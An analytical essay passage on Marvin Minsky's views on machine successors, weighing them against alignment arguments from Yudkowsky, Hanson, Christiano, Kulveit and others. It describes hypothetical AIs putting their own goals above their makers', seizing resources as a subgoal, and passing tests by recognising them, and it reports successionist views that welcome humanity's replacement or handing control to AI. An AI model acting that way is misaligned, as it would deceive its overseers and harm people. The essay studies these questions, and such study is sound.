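Scholars cite the essay for different purposes, and not always to call Minsky a successionist. Harris cites it for a forecast, listing Minsky with Moravec, Bostrom, Ray Kurzweil and Eliezer Yudkowsky as futurists who argued that AI would overtake human intelligence early in the twenty-first century. He adds in a footnote, more accurately, that Minsky gave no explicit dates. For Minsky's views on machine consciousness, Harris quotes a different work, from 1991, in which Minsky wrote that some machines were already "potentially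 more conscious than are people".

Erler says that Moravec and Minsky suggested replacing humans with AI successors could be desirable, "at least if certain conditions are met". This comes close to calling Minsky's essay successionist, although Erler does not use the word. Erler is right that Minsky approves, but the essay offers few conditions. Minsky asks what the successors should know and how many there should be, but does not say which answers would make the replacement a mistake.

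Erler was replying to Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), who argue in *Human Extinction and AI* that humans have absolute intrinsic value and that we should protect them from extinction. They propose AI successors as insurance, in case a catastrophe such as runaway climate change kills everyone anyway. In their answer to Erler, they still think such successors are worth creating, but not as a way to hasten human extinction. Minsky, by contrast, wants machine successors even if no catastrophe happens.

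Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, describe a movement they call Apocalyptic AI, whose members despair of slow, mortal human minds and look forward to a glorious new world of AIs and uploaded people. Geraci traces its structure to Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. The criticism seems to fit Minsky, who also complained about slow brains and short lives, but Geraci and Robinson name Moravec and Kurzweil as the main sources, and the minor contributors they list include Drexler but not Minsky. Minsky's essay also has no counterpart to Moravec's vision of minds spreading across the universe.

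### Does the label fit?

Minsky forecasts that machines will succeed us, and he welcomes this because he expects it to bring longer lives, greater wisdom and release from "the limitations of biology". Whether he also calls for it depends on how one reads his last lines. He writes that we owe our minds to all the creatures that lived and died in the course of evolution, and that our job is to keep their work from ending in "meaningless waste". He evidently thinks machines could carry on that work. A successionist could quote this passage with approval, along with the one where he wants ethics to consider larger beings than individuals, such as cultures and sciences, since a science might continue without any humans.

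But Minsky never calls for human extinction or asks people to stand aside. Nor does he argue that it would be wrong to give machines human values, as successionists do in Samuel's definition. In most of the essay, the heirs are people who have changed their own bodies and brains, so "transhumanist" describes it better there. "Successionist" fits mainly the passages about newly designed minds.

This verdict does not mean the essay is harmless. Torres objects that the word "successionism" obscures a wider family of views, all of which share a plan to create or become a posthuman species and then replace humanity with it. Some proponents want to create separate successors and others want to transform themselves, and Torres expects the two groups to argue increasingly in public about who the posthumans should be. Torres's examples of the second group include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who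 has argued that we must merge with machines to survive.

Leithauser pointed out in 1989 that transforming people could also end the species. He wrote that in Moravec's future, individuals might become immortal while humanity as a whole "would vanish". Erler calls this a "benign" form of extinction, because the people who made up humanity would live on as members of a new species. Humanity would end this way if everyone followed Minsky's plan to the end. Minsky does not say that everyone must follow it, and he gives no sign that he would regret this outcome.

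Extinction of this kind is benign only if the people survive it. If a functional copy of your brain is you, they do, and Minsky's robots are us, as he hoped. Otherwise, each completed replacement ends a human life and leaves a machine with that person's memories. People who wanted only to live longer would then have brought about the world that successionists want.

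## Whether the heirs would share our aims: Minsky's own warning and the alignment reply

Minsky hoped that the robots would keep the work of evolution from going to waste. They could do this only if their aims resembled ours. In the essay, he asks what our mind-children should know and who should decide their attributes, but he offers no way of giving them our aims. He comes closest when he proposes new kinds of "unnatural selection" that could advance "explicit plans and goals". He doesn't say whose goals these would be, or how a designer would check that the new minds had adopted them.

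Minsky's sentence about things that can reproduce themselves does not address whether our heirs would share our aims. Only the magazine version mentions maintaining control over them. There, the sentence follows a passage about self-copying microfactories and the wealth they would bring, so Minsky may have been thinking more of runaway machinery than of disobedient minds. Control is also different from shared aims. We would have less need to control our heirs if we could trust them to want the right things, and their aims would matter most if we could not control them. Minsky understood this, because he had written about it a decade earlier.

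### Three risks in a science-fiction afterword

In 1983 Minsky wrote an afterword to *True Names*, Vernor Vinge's story about hackers who meet in a simulated world. A slightly different version is online as *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"* (1984). Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on alignment, highlighted the afterword's main warning in *Minsky on AI risk in the 80s and 90s*.

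Minsky predicted that people would stop writing programs step by step. They would express what they wanted in words, gestures or examples, and "intention-understanding programs" would write the code. Many people now use AI coding agents much like this. He thought the change would bring "very serious risks" and described three.

The first risk comes from letting a servant choose how to reach a goal. The more methods it is free to use, the more likely it is to misinterpret the goal in a way we notice only when it is too late to turn back. One of Minsky's examples is W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a couple wish for £200 and receive that sum as compensation for their son's death.

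The second is self-deception. People often say they know what they want but can't quite express it. Minsky thought this assumed a simple self with unmixed wishes, and that nobody has one. If a mind is a society of processes with different goals, as he believed, clearer instructions won't be enough, because there may be no settled wish for them to express. A smoker may want both to quit and to have a cigarette, and a machine that gives people what they want would have to pick one.

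The third risk, which Minsky called the "ultimate risk", was that people would sooner or later design programs that pursue goals and make themselves more and more powerful. People would be tempted to do this both for the power and to avoid working out their own desires. If a genie offered you three wishes, he asked, wouldn't you first ask it to tell you what you want most? With machines this powerful, he warned, "the slightest accident of careless design" would be enough for them to put their goals ahead of ours.

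Minsky gave four examples from fiction. The robots in Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* protect people from themselves, and the computer in *Colossus* decides on its own to save us from an enemy. HAL, in Arthur C. Clarke's *2001*, decides that people cannot properly appreciate the mission they gave it. Only the Mailman, in Vinge's story, has ambitions unconnected with its makers' wishes. So Minsky did not expect the danger to come mainly from malice. Muehlhauser's timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* lists the 1984 text with Williamson's story under the fragility and complexity of human values, an idea that alignment researchers developed more than twenty years later.

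### The chess machine

In the afterword, things go wrong because of an accident, but Minsky later gave an example in which the machine does exactly what its designers intended. Muehlhauser quotes Drexler's recollection of a conversation with Minsky from about 1990. Minsky remarked that for an infant, learning language is a subgoal of getting a drink of water, and that in the same way, a machine trying to play perfect chess might adopt the subgoal of converting the resources of the universe into computers.

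Chess has roughly 5 × 10^44 legal positions. A computer that checked a billion billion positions per second would need about 5 × 10^26 seconds to check them all, which is more than a billion times the age of the universe. Shortcuts would greatly reduce the work, but more hardware would still help until the machine had solved the game. The goal of perfect chess would give it no reason to leave any matter alone, including the matter in people.

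Muehlhauser sees Minsky's example of a chess machine as an early statement of the now-standard argument that acquiring resources in ways dangerous to humans is a natural subgoal of almost any final goal. The example comes from a recollection that Drexler published in 2015, so the wording may not be Minsky's. It is still awkward for the essay, because the machine would have no reason to spare us even though we built it and it inherited one of our oldest games.

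### Could Minsky believe both?

Minsky's warning doesn't contradict his optimism, because someone can hope for an outcome and also think a small mistake would ruin it. The two fit together best if people become machines gradually. A functional copy of a brain should keep its owner's wants, however muddled, along with their memories. Nobody would have to write those wants down, so Minsky's worry that we can't state our wishes would matter much less.

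This protection weakens once people start improving themselves. Minsky wanted to extend the capacity of each brain region and add abilities biology never provided. If a person's aims come from a balance among many processes, strengthening only some of those processes could upset it. Someone who greatly increased their appetite for solving problems but not their affection for other people might keep their memories and still become a rather different person.

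Newly designed minds would have no such protection. Their designers would have to choose aims for them, although Minsky had argued in 1984 that we don't clearly know our own. In the essay he adds that people still cannot resolve conflicts between individual goals and global interests, and that we leave important decisions to chance when we are unsure. He offers these failings as reasons to want greater wisdom, but they are also reasons to doubt that we would design our heirs well. When he discusses cultures and sciences as larger beings, he warns against any that get "locked into forms that resist all further growth", a description that would fit a universe full of chess computers. But he never applies the warning to the mind-children, and his closing "Yes, but they will be our children" sounds much more confident than the afterword justifies.

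### Why our values might not carry over

Alignment writers have turned the worry into a general argument, which applies to Minsky's heirs as follows:

1. A machine does not acquire human values just because humans built it.
2. Most of the aims a powerful machine could have would, if it pursued them fully, produce a world with little that we value.
3. Unless its makers manage to pass on their values, the machine will probably end up with aims of that kind.
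4. So a powerful heir that nobody had aligned would probably waste what Minsky wanted to save.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on alignment, gives a well-known defence of the argument in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He asks the reader to imagine a mind with nearly all human values except boredom. It might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Similarly, a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts should try several, then keep playing the best. Yudkowsky expects most goal-directed machines to behave this way, exploring only as long as it helps them achieve their goals. He thinks wanting novelty for its own sake is a peculiarity that evolution happened to give us.

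Another of his imagined minds values the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend but does not care whether it has really done either. A third makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, much as in the world without consciousness that Erler describes.

These examples show that losing a single value could be disastrous. Yudkowsky grants that not every loss would be, and he relies on a long series of earlier posts for much of the argument. He also has in mind machines that pursue their aims as far as they can. A machine whose aims were moderate and mixed, more like a person's, might lack boredom and still leave the world tolerable.

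Successionists often reply that this concern is parochial, and that we should welcome minds unlike our own. Yudkowsky would be glad to see a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he could not understand. But he points out that wanting such variety is itself a human value. A machine whose only goal is paperclips would not share it and would fill the universe with paperclips. He adds that any standard for improving on human morality would have to exist physically somewhere, and that it exists "in our brains alone".

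That was more plausible in 2009. AI systems trained on human writing can now describe in detail what people value, so some of the information exists outside our heads. But a system can have that information without pursuing what people value, just as a con artist can understand a victim's hopes without sharing them.

Few alignment writers have answered Minsky's essay itself, and they are more likely to cite him as an ally. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (MIT Technology Review, 2016), Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell list him with Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good among the prominent thinkers who had pointed to the risks. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, gives Google's co-founder Larry Page and Richard Sutton as its examples of people who would accept human extinction. Hanson, who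 opposes Yudkowsky, also cites Minsky with approval, but for the idea of mind children.

### Hanson's reply

In a 2023 Quillette essay, Hanson argues that future AIs would be our descendants rather than something like invading aliens. He defines "genes" broadly, as whatever shapes the behaviour of you and your descendants, and argues that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. Developers are now giving AIs tendencies to express and value things like laughter, friendship, law and inquiry, because they want machines that can share our world. When those AIs help build better ones, they will tend to pass these features on. Hanson thinks that fighting your descendants because they seem strange is "a huge evolutionary mistake".

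He compares AI to space travel. Suppose someone wanted to keep everyone on Earth because space is so large that its inhabitants would eventually outnumber us and might kill us. Most people would find this absurd, since those inhabitants would be our own descendants.

The appeal to evolution is the weakest part, because the fact that natural selection favors something gives us no reason to want it. Hanson makes a stronger case in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He takes them to argue that we cannot predict what powerful AIs will want, because training tells us little about what a mind will want later, and that most of the things AIs could want would lead them to kill us. Hanson objects that the same reasoning would also count against any descendants who change. Human culture also changes what people want in unpredictable ways, and our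 distant biological descendants may have values we would find horrible. He asks why we should prevent AIs from existing if we don't try to prevent those descendants from existing.

Some people answer that AI will change faster. Hanson replies that human values can change quickly too, and he doubts that clock time matters more than the number of events the creatures experience. He also suspects that past training has some predictive value, and he thinks people might keep influencing AIs for a long time by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest.

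One commenter on Hanson's post answers with an analogy to engines. Most ways of banging iron together do not make a good engine, and random changes to a blueprint would ruin one, but an engineer who understands engines can improve them. In the same way, beings who love fun can deliberately create others who love it. The objection is to change that isn't guided by anyone who holds those values.

I think this answers the charge that the argument condemns all change, but it leaves open how much people steer their human descendants. Parents don't design their children's values, but they teach children whose brains already have human capacities for affection and boredom. A kitten given the same upbringing turns out quite differently. AI developers have to produce through training what parents can mostly take for granted. If Hanson is right that people will have a long time to correct mistakes,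 developers may manage it. But correcting an AI's aims for years is a form of alignment, so his most hopeful scenario depends on the work he thinks alignment writers exaggerate the need for.

Others reject the idea that unaligned machines would have more or less random aims. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that this intuition often comes from the stereotype of a machine whose only aim is to make paperclips. The evidence for how people picture such machines is a Twitter poll, but the case against random aims does not depend on the poll, because training a machine on human writing is far from giving it aims at random.

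The same post quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose position lies between the two camps. Many people feel we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they do. Christiano traced this feeling to comparing AIs with children, and argued that comparing them with corporations would be just as accurate. A company that spread through the universe maximising its profits would not obviously be doing anything worthwhile. Still, he guessed that an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms might recover about 25% of the value lost if alignment fails, though he said more thought could move the figure to zero or above 90%. He preferred to build aligned AI first, because people who keep control can still hand it over later.

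### What training passes on

Experiments can partly answer whether training gives machines the aims their developers intend. Yudkowsky and Soares argue from evolution, using examples that Hanson lists in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*. Natural selection in effect trained our ancestors to seek energy-rich food and have children, but their descendants invented sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories, and contraception. Either invention would have been very hard to predict from the training. In the same way, Yudkowsky and Soares write, "AI companies won't get what they trained for". An AI that seems obedient while it is weak might, once powerful, find an equivalent of sucralose that satisfies the urge its training produced without serving anyone.

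The comparison is limited because developers can test a model and train it again, whereas evolution could not notice that people had begun to use contraception and correct them. Hanson relies on this difference in Quillette, where he writes that developers usually monitor and test AI agents often and in great detail, so a turn to killing people would be a sudden and radical change. But tests measure behaviour, and a model that behaves well because it cares about the people it works for would get the same results as one that behaves well because it has learned to recognise tests. We also can't learn from a good result what the model would do if it were too powerful for anyone to correct, as Minsky's heirs would be.

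### Why people welcome the heirs anyway

Some people find the idea of machine children reassuring even though the heirs' aims are so uncertain. Jan Kulveit argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that the idea relieves several kinds of distress at once: developers' discomfort at knowing the dangers of their work, grief at becoming obsolete, dread of extinction and worry about ending up on the wrong side of history. Calling AIs our children lets people see their replacement as an inheritance rather than a loss. Kulveit quotes Moravec, who said he was less alarmed than many because he considered future machines our "progeny", and "ourselves in more potent form".

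Kulveit's explanation fits Minsky only loosely. Minsky was a builder who knew the dangers, but Kulveit expects the pressure to grow as human-level AI gets closer, and in 1994 human-level AI seemed far away. Saying that Minsky adopted Moravec's phrase to calm his fears would be a guess about his motives. Minsky made a similar guess when he suggested that people who didn't want to live 500 years secretly felt undeserving.

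One of Kulveit's direct arguments against succession closely resembles Minsky's last paragraph. Kulveit writes that countless generations struggled and sacrificed to get us here, so going extinct would betray them. Minsky also thinks we have an obligation to the dead, and extends it to every creature that took part in evolution, but he thinks machines could meet it. Which of them is right depends largely on what the machines would care about. Even if the machines cared about the right things, Kulveit would still object, because most people want their own children to inherit the future, and he thinks nobody now alive has the right to decide otherwise for everyone.

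Dan Hendrycks, who also wrote *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, warns in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. *The standard case for delaying AI* sets out similar reasoning. A utilitarian who wants to maximize total long-term welfare, and who favors no species, has no basic reason to prefer a future of humans to one of equally sentient AIs. The post adds that extinction would still be terrible for the people alive at the time.

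Readers debated Hendrycks's article in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*. One objected that utilitarians can have good reasons to want humans to survive and stay in control, since AIs may have no welfare or may suffer. The same commenter complained that Hendrycks treats an unwelcome conclusion as proof that impartiality is wrong, though slave owners would also have found impartiality's conclusions unwelcome. Another pointed out that even someone who wants a universe of happy AIs has to solve alignment, because a misaligned superintelligence would pursue its own arbitrary goals, which might not include anyone's happiness. A third replied that a misaligned AI could still be good at securing its own welfare. That is possible, but only if someone gave it that goal or got very lucky.

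Minsky wants longer lives and greater wisdom rather than the largest possible sum of happiness, so his essay does not rest on a utilitarian calculation. It also covers more than the dispute over AI decision-making that began in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity should hand authority to superintelligent systems. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, distinguishes such a handover, in which humans survive but AI directs their future, from successionism, whose supporters would accept a world without us.
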